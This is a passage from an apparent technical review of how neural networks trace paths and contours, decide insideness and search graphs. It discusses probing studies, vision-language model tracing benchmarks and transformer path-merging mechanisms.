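Even where each location covers only a few pixels, its receptive field is much larger. After block 4 it is 99 pixels wide and will usually include parts of several contours. A location on an unmarked contour may therefore respond to a marked dash nearby, and a probe could misclassify this response as a label on the wrong contour. Such errors should cluster where contours run close together, whereas a label that had actually spread to the wrong contour would continue along it, away from where the two come close.

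### A probe for every dash

A researcher could still examine a ResNet-18's internal representations by generating new Pathfinder images, recording the position of every dash, and training a linear probe after each of the eight blocks to predict whether a given dash lies on the marked contour.

The probe should be trained only on positive images, to tell apart the dashes of the two main contours. These contours are equally long, but one has both circles and the other has none. If the comparison included the shorter distractors, the probe could succeed by recognising length alone. Negative images have a similar flaw, because both long contours carry a circle and length alone identifies the marked ones.

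For the coarse later blocks, the researcher can divide each location's square into smaller ones and train a separate classifier for each. At block 5, a square 16 pixels wide divides into sixteen squares, each 4 pixels wide. All sixteen classifiers use the same activations, but each classifies only dashes centred in its own small square. If they all succeed, the activations contain information about position within the larger square.

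If labels spread from both circles, the probe should recognise the dashes at the ends of the marked contour first and the seventh and eighth last. With dead-end filling, the unmarked contour would disappear from its ends inwards, and the probe's accuracy along the marked contour would not depend on position.

These comparisons need the same controls for straight-line distance and untrained weights as in mazes. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) shows how strong the effect of distance can be in networks not trained to trace. Singal gave probes the activations of two patches from the same object in a photograph and measured how often the probes recognised that the patches belonged together. In DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, the probability was 0.74 for patches less than three patches apart, and between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the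 object's size, for those 15 to 22 apart. Singal regards the decline itself as close to expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features. On contour images, the same effect could make distant dashes seem to receive the path label in later layers.

A per-dash probe also assumes that the mark looks alike in every image. A network might instead give each contour an arbitrary code of its own and check whether the codes at the two circles match. Finding such codes takes a probe that compares two locations. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, built one to decide whether two patches belong to the same object, and Singal's work follows theirs. For activations x and y, it computes

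σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ is again the sigmoid function, the matrices W₁ and W₂ select the features to compare, and b is a number learned in training. On DINOv2-Large, an earlier model in the same family, it was right 90.2% of the time at its best layer, about three quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. A simpler probe that just added up a contribution from each patch did considerably worse, as one would expect, since a sum can't tell whether two codes match.

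In a contour network, x would come from a circle and y from a dash. The researcher would find the first layer at which the two match and measure how that layer changes with path distance. The same probe could compare two dashes on a contour with no circle. If those match just as early, the network is grouping all the contours at once, not spreading a label specifically from the circles.

### Contour detection without tracing

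Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, examined the layers of feedforward networks trained to detect contours, a task that requires no tracing. Each image contains 256 small striped patches on an irregular grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patches line up to form a path, and the network has to distinguish these images from the rest.

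Linear classifiers trained on the output of each layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for recognising objects, never exceeded 60% accuracy when the network had random weights. Accuracy peaked at 68% when the network had been trained on object recognition, and at 94.3% after further training on contours. In the networks trained on contours, a classifier on the second convolutional layer scored 59.6% and one on the final pooling layer scored 91.5%.

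Those last two figures come from two separate networks, each trained with the classifier attached at that layer. They show how well networks of different depths can learn the task, but not whether a contour emerges in one network's activations from layer to layer.

Doshi and colleagues also built versions with the same number of layers but much smaller receptive fields, 11 to 33 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer compared with 195 in AlexNet. Accuracy at that layer ranged from 52% to 71%, against 89% for AlexNet, so a wider receptive field helps. But even a 195-pixel field doesn't cover the whole contour. The patches are about 32 pixels apart in a 512-pixel-wide image, so an AlexNet unit at this layer covers roughly six of the 12 aligned patches when the path is fairly straight. The network can answer correctly by detecting a few neighbouring patches that line up, without connecting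 one end of the path to the other.

Accuracy depends on the alignment of the patches. When the researchers shifted the patches sideways by up to 8 pixels, which left them close together and similarly oriented but broke up the smooth path, accuracy fell to near chance. Any network that traces dashed contours needs a way to test whether one element continues another. These results are good evidence that feedforward networks can learn such a test, but the images have no starting point from which a label could spread.

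### Next-dot probes in vision-language models

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to path tracing. It asks vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to start at a given point on a line and list the colours of the dots along it. In these models, a vision encoder, usually a transformer, processes the image in small patches and passes the result to a language model.

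The models traced poorly when lines ran close together. On spirals with eight dots, people's accuracy only fell from 100% to 98.6% as the turns got closer together, while GPT-5.4's fell from 94.7% to 20.3%. On the tightest spirals, most of GPT-5.4's errors were jumps to the neighbouring turn. Extended reasoning raised its score there by 55.5 points, but its written reasoning shifted from following the line to reconstructing the spiral's geometry, for example by dividing it into rings. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from solving the task without tracing.

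Hong and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights are public. Its vision encoder has 27 blocks and its language model has 36 layers. They drew a straight line with four coloured dots and an "S" at the start, either alone or with one or two parallel lines beside it. They then trained two linear probes on the activations at each dot. One predicted the dot's own colour, with 100% accuracy at the encoder's best block. The other predicted the colour of the next dot along the line, for which chance accuracy was one in seven.

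The next-dot probe was most accurate at block 24, near the end of the encoder. The table gives its accuracy there and the share of images in which the model listed all four colours correctly. The table also includes control images in which other objects replaced the parallel lines.

| Beside the line | Next-dot probe (%) | All four dots correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0 | 100 |
| One parallel line | 48.4 | 97.7 |
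| Two parallel lines | 36.6 | 27.7 |
| Black shapes | 55.6 | 99.0 |
| Coloured shapes, random positions | 49.4 | 100 |
| Coloured shapes, aligned | 48.7 | 98.0 |
| The dots of two parallel lines, without the lines | 46.6 | 99.3 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that nearby paths weaken the information needed to continue along the right one. The controls suggest that this explains only about half of the probe's loss. The probe loses 10.4 points when the extra dots appear without lines and another 10.0 when lines connect them. The first loss probably has little to do with paths, because the probe has to predict a colour, and the extra dots add nearby colours that make this harder. Hong and colleagues themselves expect some loss of this kind.

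The 57.0% accuracy for a line on its own also doesn't show that the encoder traced the line, or even that it represents the order of the dots. The probe reads the first three dots. The first has one neighbour, the next dot on the line, and the other two have a neighbour on each side. If the activations at a dot contained its neighbours' colours but nothing about direction, a probe could be right every time at the first dot and half the time at the other two, for an average of 67%.

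The model also traced almost perfectly in several conditions where the probe was wrong more than half the time. It must get the order from another source, perhaps the positions of the dots, which the language model can compare directly.

### Attention and similarity between dots

Hong and colleagues used two further measures to see whether the model favours the right continuation over a nearby line. Both start from the second dot on the line in question. The first is

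Δ_attn = a(2→3) − ½[a(2→d₁) + a(2→d₂)],

where a(2→3) is the attention from the second dot to the third, and d₁ and d₂ are the second dots on the two nearby lines. The other replaces attention with similarity between activations:

Δ_repr = cos(h₂, h₃) − max[cos(h₂, h_d₁), cos(h₂, h_d₂)].

Here h stands for the activations at a dot, and the cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. Positive values of either measure favour the correct next dot.

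The researchers varied how much the nearby lines resembled the one to be traced. The model was right 76.7% of the time when the nearby lines ran parallel to the target line and repeated its colours at the second and third dots, and 99.7% of the time when they differed from it in both colour and angle. The attention and similarity measures were both lowest in the first case and highest in the second. Attention differed in the early and middle blocks of the encoder, and similarity differed in both the encoder and the language model.

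But the repeated colours make these measures hard to interpret. If the second dot is red on all three lines, the measures compare a red dot with a green one on its own line and with red ones on the others. Two red dots will tend to have similar activations whether or not the model is following a line, and attention also often favours similar-looking patches.

A masking experiment gives firmer evidence that the nearby dots interfere. When the lines were most alike, hiding the matching dot on a nearby line raised accuracy from 76.5% to 90.0%, while hiding a random empty spot had no effect on accuracy. Masking removes a distraction from the image, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mark at one dot produces a mark at the next.

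### From the next dot to the start

Hong and colleagues probed every fourth block of the encoder, its last block, and seven layers of the language model. In the language model's first layer, the next-dot probe scored 41.1%, 34.0% and 25.3% with zero, one and two parallel lines, lower than at block 24 but in the same order. A second model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed a similar overall pattern. All these figures pool the first three dots, so the layer profiles also can't show whether information reaches one dot at an earlier layer than another. The lines are straight, so path distance and straight-line distance are the same.

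The encoder probably does not spread a label from the start of the path. Hong and colleagues studied general-purpose models and did not train them specifically to trace lines. In such models, the encoder also processes the image without access to the question, so its input does not indicate that the "S" matters. If a label spreads at all, it more likely does so in the language model.

A small change to the experiment would test whether a label spreads along the path. In the images with parallel lines, the first dot has a different colour on each line, so a probe could be trained at the later dots to predict the colour of the first dot on the same line. If a label spreads from the start, that colour should become readable at the second dot in an earlier layer than at the third, and at the third earlier than at the fourth. The spirals would make this a much better test, because they separate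 path distance from straight-line distance.

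## Deciding what is inside a closed curve: counting crossings or spreading a label

Deciding which pixels lie inside a closed curve is a useful comparison for path tracing, because two methods solve it exactly and only one of them spreads a label. The colouring method starts at the border of the image and spreads an "outside" label until the curve blocks it. Any pixel the label never reaches is inside. The ray method follows a straight line from a pixel to the edge of the image and counts how many times the line crosses the curve. If the count is odd, the pixel is inside.

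Ullman considered both methods as explanations of how people judge what is inside a curve. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) built a neural network for each method, then examined what networks learn from examples. Each image contains one closed curve, one pixel thick, made of horizontal and vertical pieces. The curve never crosses or touches itself and stays away from the image border. More than 10⁴⁷ such curves fit in a 32×32 image, so a network can't memorise them all.

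### Both methods on one small curve

The U-shaped curve below, drawn with # signs, has a notch that opens at the top. The notch is outside the curve, and the space enclosed by the # signs is inside.

```
Ray method:              Colouring method:
sum after layer 2        step at which label arrives

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
4 # # # 2 # # # 0        0 # # # 1 # # # 0
4 # 3 # 2 # 1 # 0        0 # . # 2 # . # 0
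4 # 3 # 2 # 1 # 0        0 # . # 3 # . # 0
2 # 1 # # # 1 # 0        0 # . # # # . # 0
2 # 1 1 1 1 1 # 0        0 # . . . . . # 0
0 # # # # # # # 0        0 # # # # # # # 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

On the left, every pixel inside the curve has an odd number and every pixel outside it has an even number. On the right, the label reaches the bottom of the notch at step 3 and never reaches the pixels shown as dots.

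### The ray method in four layers

The ray network needs only four convolutional layers. Let X be 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, and let row i + 1 be the row below row i. Layer 1 multiplies each pixel by the one below it, which for ones and zeros is the same as

max(0, X_(i,j) + X_(i+1,j) − 1).

The product is 1 only where a curve pixel has another curve pixel directly beneath it. Layer 2 sums these products from each pixel to the right-hand edge, using a filter one pixel high and as wide as the image.

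The products are necessary because a ray can touch the curve without crossing it. In the fifth row of the small curve, the third pixel is inside but has four curve pixels to its right, so counting curve pixels would wrongly place it outside. Three of the four form the bottom of the notch, where the curve comes down from above and goes back up. They have no curve pixels beneath them, so they contribute 0. The right-hand wall contributes 1, which makes the sum odd. Where the curve comes up from below and goes back down, as at the top of each arm, it contributes 2, which also leaves the parity unchanged. A piece of curve contributes 1 only if it continues from above the row to below it.

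Layers 3 and 4 determine whether the sum n is odd or even. For each even number k, layer 3 has three units, which compute max(0, n − k + ½), max(0, n − k) and max(0, n − k − ½). Layer 4 multiplies their outputs by 2, −4 and 2 and adds up the results for all k. If n is 2, the units for k = 2 output ½, 0 and 0, which contribute 1 to the total. The units for k = 0 output 2½, 2 and 1½, which contribute 5 − 8 + 3 = 0, and the units for larger k all output 0. The total is therefore 1, which means the point is outside the curve. If n is odd, every group of three contributes 0, so the total is 0, which means the point is inside.

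This network doesn't spread a label across the image layer by layer. A linear probe on layer 2 couldn't separate inside from outside, because a crossing count of 1 means inside and lies between 0 and 2, which both mean outside. A linear probe on layer 3 could separate them for every pixel at once, including those at the bottom of a deep notch.

A filter as wide as the image is unusual, so Villalobos and colleagues also replaced it with a series of dilated 3×3 filters. The first adds to each pixel the value one pixel to its right, the next adds the value two pixels to the right, then four, and so on. The reach doubles at each layer, as in path merging, but it always extends along a straight row, whatever the shape of the curve. A 42-pixel-wide image needs six of these layers, for a total of nine in the network.

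### The colouring method as a recurrent network

Each step of the colouring method expands the outside label into neighbouring pixels, then erases it from any pixel on the curve. Villalobos and colleagues built this from a ConvLSTM, a recurrent convolutional network with gates that control what it stores and passes on. An output gate switches on wherever the surrounding 3×3 patch contains a label. A stored map holds 0 on the curve and 1 elsewhere, and multiplying the two blocks the label at the curve. (The derivation takes tanh(1) to be ½ when it is about 0.76, but the construction still works because the gate only needs a clearly positive input.)

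An even simpler recurrent network needs only one unit per pixel. It applies the same rule that Ringel and de Bem set by hand for mazes, with the curve as the walls and the image border as the start. Unlike the ConvLSTM's label, its label can't pass through a gap that is open only diagonally.

The two methods need very different amounts of depth as the curve becomes more folded. Suppose a curve winds into a tight spiral, with one pixel of space between neighbouring strands. Every second gap is outside the curve, so the label has to spread along a channel that fills about a quarter of the image.

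| Layers or steps needed | Small curve above | Tight spiral, 42×42 | Tight spiral, 84×84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray method, row-wide filter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ray method, dilated filters | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Colouring method | 3 | about 400 | about 1,700 |

The ray method also needs a larger network as the curve folds more. Layer 3 needs more units to handle the extra crossings, but the number of layers stays the same.

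The two methods agree on every curve of this kind but differ when the curve is cut. If we delete the right-hand curve pixel in the third row of the small example, the colouring method spreads the outside label through the whole inside. The ray method reverses its answer for every pixel to the left of the gap in the second and third rows, and for no others. The methods also differ when a small closed curve lies inside a larger one. The label from the border reaches neither interior, so the colouring method labels both as inside, whereas the ray method classifies the smaller interior as outside because rays from it cross the curves an even number of times.

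### What the trained networks learned

Villalobos and colleagues trained networks on three families of curves. Polar curves join up to 24 points arranged around a centre, Spiral curves wind around in bands of varying thickness, and Digs curves are rectangles with up to ten slots cut into them. Each family had 95,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified every pixel off the curve correctly.

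The feedforward networks included the dilated design, a version without dilation, the ray network with its row-wide filter, and U-Net, which is widely used to outline structures in medical images. The recurrent networks had one or two ConvLSTM layers. Most started with the border already labelled as outside, so part of the colouring was already done.

The dilated network, U-Net and the two-layer ConvLSTM all scored close to 100% on new Polar curves. The row-wide ray network and the single-layer ConvLSTM did much worse, even on their training images, although each could represent an exact solution. Parity may be part of the problem for the ray network. A partly correct count is of little use because missing a single crossing reverses the answer.

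None of the successful networks could handle new families of curves. Villalobos and colleagues then trained recurrent networks on small images from a fourth family, Random Walk, and these networks did much better. The table gives the share of images that different networks got entirely right.

| Network and training | Test curves | Correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated, U-Net or two-layer ConvLSTM, trained on Polar | Polar | close to 100% |
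| DeepLabv3+, tuned on Polar and Spiral | Polar and Spiral | 36.58% |
| DeepLabv3+, tuned on Polar and Spiral | Digs | 2.18% |
| Recurrent, trained on large Random Walk images | Spiral and Digs | under 40% |
| Recurrent, trained on small Random Walk images | Polar, Spiral and Digs | at least 80% |
| Recurrent, taught every step of colouring | Polar, Spiral and Digs | over 99% |

DeepLabv3+ is a feedforward network designed for photographs. Training on more varied images didn't necessarily help. The dilated network's test accuracy fell by more than 6 points when it trained on Polar and Spiral together, even though it got nearly all its training images right.

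To see what the dilated network had learned, the researchers looked at which images most strongly activated individual units. One unit in layer 2 responded most to close parallel lines, and one in layer 6 to the space in the middle of a spiral. They concluded that the network recognises features of its training curves. Images for a few units are weak evidence on their own, but the network's failure on new families of curves supports this conclusion, because either exact method would have worked on them.

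A partial version of the ray method is harder to rule out. A network that had learned parity only for the crossing counts common in its training images would fail on curves with more crossings. Networks trained on Polar curves with few vertices did fail on Polar curves with more vertices. Sorting the errors by number of crossings would test this explanation, as would cutting the curve.

An advancing front isn't enough to show that a recurrent network is colouring. In a two-layer ConvLSTM trained on Polar and Spiral curves, the outside label spread from the border, but it also spread from the curve in both directions, so the network had learned to expand the label but not to block it.

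### Colouring learned from small images

Small images need fewer steps, which makes a recurrent network easier to train. Villalobos and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on Random Walk images from 8 to 42 pixels wide. The best training sizes were 14 pixels for one kind and 18 for the other. These networks did well on all three original families when run for 60 steps on the 42-pixel images.

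Pictures of the two-layer ConvLSTM's successive outputs show the outside region growing inwards and stopping at the curve. This and the success on new families are good evidence that the network learned to colour. Its internal activations differ from those of the hand-built network, because its stored map changes along with the label instead of staying fixed. The first of its two layers also seems to solve the problem alone, even though training a network with just one such layer failed.

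Villalobos and colleagues report training on small images only for recurrent networks, so their results don't separate the improvement due to recurrence from the improvement due to smaller images. A feedforward network that learned to colour from small images would also be at a disadvantage on larger ones, because it couldn't run extra steps.

The colouring rule is easy to learn. It depends on six binary values (the labels of a pixel and its four neighbours, and whether the pixel is on the curve), so there are only 64 cases. Given the correct result of every step, the simpler recurrent network learned the rule from fewer than 1,000 examples, though only about 40% of random starting weights led to zero training error. Discovering the rule from final answers alone is hard.

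Current general-purpose models also have difficulty with such tasks. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which animals are inside an enclosure and which points in a maze are reachable. GPT-6 Astra answered 35.33% of the enclosure questions and 70.67% of the maze questions correctly, while Claude-Haiku-5.5 scored 42.33% and 1.00%. Random answers would score about 5% on either. Label spreading solves both tasks, so a model with a general spreading routine might do fairly well on both, though other differences between the questions could also affect the scores. *CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out how several closed curves nest inside one another. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 71.1% of the easy images right and 28.7% of a harder set that includes maze-like curves.

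### Open curves among distractors

The ray method can be shallow because, for a single closed curve, it uses only the total number of crossings, not the order in which the curve passes through them. Path tracing has no obvious equivalent total. If a contour is alone in the image, checking for line ends shows whether it is open or closed, but Ullman points out that this fails when other contours are present, because the ends may belong to them. Counting crossings between two marked points also fails, because a distractor that passes between them changes the count without affecting whether they are connected.

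If there are several curves and the network has to decide whether a point is inside a particular one, counting all the crossings is not enough. The network needs to know which crossings belong to that curve, and finding out seems to require path tracing.

*Grid Graph Reachability Problems*, by Allender, Barrington and colleagues, gives a more general reason to doubt that path tracing has an exact shortcut as shallow as the ray method. It covers the problem of deciding whether a path connects two given points in a grid where links lead from some points to their neighbours. In one version, each point has at most one link in and one link out, so paths never branch or cross. This version is much like following one curve among others, and it is essentially as hard as solving a maze. The proof uses the trick of walking through a maze with one hand on the wall, which turns a branching maze into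 a single path without branches.

Allender and colleagues also proved that these problems are at least as hard as evaluating any logical formula made of nested "and"s and "or"s. They convert the formula into a grid where a path exists exactly when the formula is true. Parts joined by "and" become sections the path must cross one after another, and parts joined by "or" become alternative routes.

The four-layer ray network belongs to TC⁰, the class of networks with a fixed number of layers of threshold-like units and a size that grows no faster than some power of the image size. If such a network could trace every curve exactly, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains the formula problem. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are equal.

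This argument is compatible with path merging, which needs far fewer layers than one per step, so it doesn't imply that path tracing needs a layer for each step. It also applies only to exact solutions for curves of unlimited length. The yes-or-no version of Pathfinder uses contours of at most 14 dashes, so a shallow network could score well with a rule that works on nearly all of them but fails on longer or more tightly folded ones.

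## Transformers that merge paths on graphs

Transformers trained to find paths in graphs can learn path merging, and their reach can grow much faster than one step per layer. The best evidence is in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, where Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a small trained network's algorithm from its activations and attention weights. Their account is probably the most complete so far of how a feedforward network finds a path.

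A graph is a set of vertices joined by links. The network receives the links as a list in random order, so the input has no walls or dashes to detect. A transformer splits this list into tokens and keeps separate activations for each one. In every layer, attention compares each token with the others and copies information mostly from those that match best.

### The search task

Saparov and colleagues used graphs whose links run in one direction and never form a loop. The network receives a graph, a start vertex and a goal, and must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The start may have several outgoing links, so the network has to look ahead to choose one that leads to the goal.

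Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps the network must search from the start. This is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If the goal is 12 steps away but the longest wrong branch is three steps long, the lookahead is three, because searching that far is enough to rule out every wrong branch.

Simple random graphs mostly had a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to search further. The researchers therefore generated graphs with every lookahead up to 20 in equal proportions. The decoy branches in these graphs are about as long as the correct path, and extra vertices with random links make it hard to guess the answer from how many links a vertex has. After training on 883 million examples, a six-layer transformer was nearly perfect on new graphs of up to 41 vertices.

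### From attention weights to an algorithm

Saparov and colleagues' method works on one input at a time and has five steps:

1. Run the network normally and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight of the final token, once to zero and once to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than a set threshold, mark that attention operation as important.
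3. Do the same in the earlier layers. An operation there is important if changing it disturbs an important operation in the last layer or lowers the score of the answer.
4. Find out what each important operation depends on. Replace a vertex number in the input with an unused one, or blank out a position, and check whether the match between the two tokens changes. If it does, one of them carries information about that vertex or position.
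5. Rebuild the computation from the first layer, where each token holds only its own vertex number and position. Keep an operation if its two tokens already hold the information it depends on, and add that information to the receiving token. At the end, drop every operation that doesn't lead to the answer.

The resulting diagram shows what information each token passed to which other tokens at each layer. None of the five steps depends on the model using a particular algorithm. Path merging is introduced afterwards as a hypothesis about what the diagrams should contain.

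### Nine vertices in a chain

Suppose the links form a single chain from vertex 1 to vertex 9. At each layer of path merging, every vertex extends its set of reachable vertices by adding the set of a vertex at the boundary of its own set. The table shows three of the nine sets when every merge is as large as possible.

| After layer | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
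| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

The first layer only reads the links. At layer 2, vertex 1 copies from vertex 2, at layer 3 from vertex 3, and at layer 4 from vertex 5. Vertices 6 to 9 therefore all join vertex 1's set at layer 4. A label spreading from vertex 1 would add one vertex per layer and take eight layers to reach vertex 9.

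The sets at vertices 3 and 5 grow as quickly as the one at vertex 1, although neither vertex is the start. The set at vertex 1 can extend four steps at layer 4 only because the set at vertex 5 already contains vertices 6 to 9. If the start were vertex 3 instead, the same sets would still be useful.

### The test on 2,000 graphs

Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead. They sorted the operations in each diagram into merges, copies from vertices reachable from the start or goal, and everything else, which they discarded. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected the final token, where the network gives its answer, to every vertex on the path.

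Path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained networks. The method did not find path merging in a network with random weights, so it doesn't produce merges from just any activations.

This is strong evidence that the merges contribute to the answer, because the method keeps only operations that have an effect when disturbed. It is weaker evidence that the merges are the whole computation, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. A stricter test would replace the network's activations with ones that match the originals only on the reachable sets, and check whether the answer stays the same.

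The diagrams also leave out any operation that doesn't lead to the answer, so they can't directly show that every vertex in the graph gathers a set. It is still fairly safe to infer that every vertex does, because the links arrive in random order and each layer applies the same weights to every token, so the network has no simple way to restrict merging to the right path in advance.

### Merges smaller than they could be

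Many merges did not join the largest sets available. In the chain, for example, vertex 1 might copy from vertex 2 instead of vertex 3 at layer 3. Vertex 2 holds only vertices 2 to 4 then, so vertex 1 would reach vertex 4 instead of vertex 5. If every vertex did the same and then merged fully at later layers, the reach after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be 1, 2, 3 and 6 steps. Vertex 9 would join vertex 1's set at layer 5 instead of layer 4.

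Saparov and colleagues point out that training does not push the network to make every merge as large as possible, because the network has more layers than it needs. Six layers of perfect merging would reach 32 steps by the count in the table, and the longest lookahead was 20.

They use this to explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. Exact doubling of the network's reach would not explain a limit of 14. The training data therefore seem to affect how far the learned merges reach, as well as whether the network learns to merge.

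Learning to merge paths also became harder as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Larger networks did not learn it more reliably. Training evidently does not always find an efficient algorithm, even when that algorithm fits in the available layers.

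*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) also reports that merging information from different tokens is a core mechanism in transformers trained on graphs. But its example path has only two steps, too few to distinguish doubling from moving one step per layer.

### Tripling the reach with matrix powers

Ye and colleagues derived an even faster form of merging in a simplified transformer. They describe an undirected graph with n vertices by its adjacency matrix A. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if vertices i and j are linked or are the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. The same entry of A^k is positive exactly when the two vertices are at most k steps apart, so a high enough power of A shows which vertices are connected by a path.

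The network begins with h_0 = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. Each layer computes

(1/n) max(0, h W hᵀ) h

and appends the result to h as extra columns. If the weight matrix W is the identity, the first layer produces

(1/n) [I + A², A + A³].

The first layer raises the highest power of A from 1 to 3. The next layer multiplies three copies of the new state and reaches A⁹, and after L layers the highest power is 3^L.

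We can also see the tripling on the graph. Suppose each vertex's region covers everything within k steps. Two vertices match if their regions overlap, so they can be up to 2k steps apart. Copying the other vertex's region adds another k steps, for a total of 3k. If the links in the nine-vertex chain ran both ways, vertex 1 would reach vertex 4 after one layer and the end of the chain after two.

The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices. Ye and colleagues proved that an L-layer network of this kind can handle every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. If its weights are nonnegative, it must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1.

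Trained networks closely matched this limit. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate only for vertices up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks only for those up to 27 steps apart. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one. Spreading a label one step per layer would cover only two or three steps, so these networks must use a faster method.

### Training graphs that are too large

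The same analysis explains why training sometimes produces link counting instead. Ye and colleagues show that, under symmetry assumptions, the weights split into two parts. One part combines information from vertices that share neighbours and computes the powers of A. The other adds up information across the whole graph, which gives the number of links at each vertex but not where they lead.

If two connected vertices are more than 3^L steps apart, the first part can't detect the connection. The second part can still predict it from their many links, so training on such pairs strengthens that part. Training on disconnected graphs weakens it, because counting links then predicts connections that don't exist.

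Leaving out the graphs that were too large fixed the problem. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on random graphs with diameters up to 9 also worked on pairs of separate chains, where the same network had failed after training on unrestricted graphs. Changing the training data helped less with the neglect minima in Ringel and de Bem's maze classifier, where rebalancing removed the shortcut but the network still didn't learn the search.

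The limit on graph size can also be too strict. A one-layer network did best when its training graphs had diameters up to 3, the largest it can handle. With a maximum of 2, it didn't generalise to longer chains, and with a maximum of 4, it struggled to learn the algorithm. Researchers comparing algorithms in trained networks should therefore choose path lengths to suit the network's depth.

Some graphs allow a correct answer without any path tracing. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers to answer questions about a single fixed graph, which they had to learn from examples of connected and unconnected pairs of vertices. The transformers learned well on low-dimensional grids whose links always run towards higher coordinates. In such a grid, one vertex can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger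 than the other's, so a network only has to learn the coordinates and compare them. The transformers had much more trouble with graphs made of many separate chains, where no such comparison works.

### How depth grows with distance

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* shows that a suitable transformer can find all the connected parts of a graph in a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the graph's diameter, with a width that grows much more slowly than the graph. The paper's conditional lower bound implies that such a network needs roughly this many layers.

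Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give an explicit doubling rule. Let B_m(i, j) mean that vertex i can reach vertex j in at most 2^m steps. Then

B_(m+1)(i, j) is true if B_m(i, k) and B_m(k, j) are both true for some vertex k.

A path of up to 16 steps consists of two paths of up to eight steps that meet at a node k. Two transformer layers can apply this rule to all pairs at once, and running the same two layers again doubles the maximum path length again. This version of path merging is therefore an unrolled recurrence.

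Their construction uses 17 layers to prepare the input and one to read off the answer. With 14 layers in between, 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 vertices, where the longest possible path has 127 steps. To use so few layers, the network needs a blank token for every combination of i, k and j, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer that uses doubling and searches by writing out one move at a time. It explores a branch, backs up at a dead end and tries another. Before each move, a version with k layers checks which neighbours lead to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten.

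Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the simple two-layer version, which doesn't look ahead, if the first layer is fixed and the training examples have a suitable structure. For the deeper versions, they proved only that suitable weights exist. Saparov and colleagues' network is therefore the main evidence that separately trained layers learn to merge paths.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

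Brinkmann and colleagues found a transformer that mostly moves one step along the path per layer, even though it could merge paths. They trained the six-layer model on binary trees with 16 vertices to write out the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It got the entire path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The first layer attaches each link's upper vertex to the token for its lower vertex. In each later layer, attention selects the link that leads down to the current vertex and copies that link's upper vertex to the final token. The search therefore starts at the goal and climbs one level in each layer after the first, so with six layers it can climb at most five levels.

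To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues predicted that layer 2 writes the vertex one level above the goal, layer 3 the vertex two levels above it, and so on. They then replaced each layer's attention output with the same layer's attention output from a different tree that had the same vertex at that level. On paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before. A stricter test like this would be useful for Saparov and colleagues' network.

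This is the closest that any of these transformers comes to label spreading. The order and speed match, and each layer uses the vertex that the previous layer found. But the information accumulates at one token rather than as a label at each location along the path.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the different algorithms. In a tree, every vertex except the root has exactly one vertex above it, so there is only one way up from the goal. In Saparov and colleagues' graphs, several links can lead to the same vertex. A search that tracks a single vertex could easily follow the wrong link, while one that stores sets of vertices avoids this problem.

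Even the tree network used merging on longer paths. It climbed from several other vertices simultaneously, stored these shorter paths at otherwise unused tokens, and joined them at the final token. If that wasn't enough, it guessed the next vertex based on which candidates were leaves. One trained network can thus combine step-by-step search, path merging and a shortcut, depending on path length.

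### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Studies of transformers trained on mazes have mostly shown how the networks store the maze. In the best network in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, linear probes for walls were most accurate at layer 2 and less accurate at later layers. The map of the maze was therefore available well before the last layers, but the probes were trained only to detect walls, so they don't show whether those layers marked a route.

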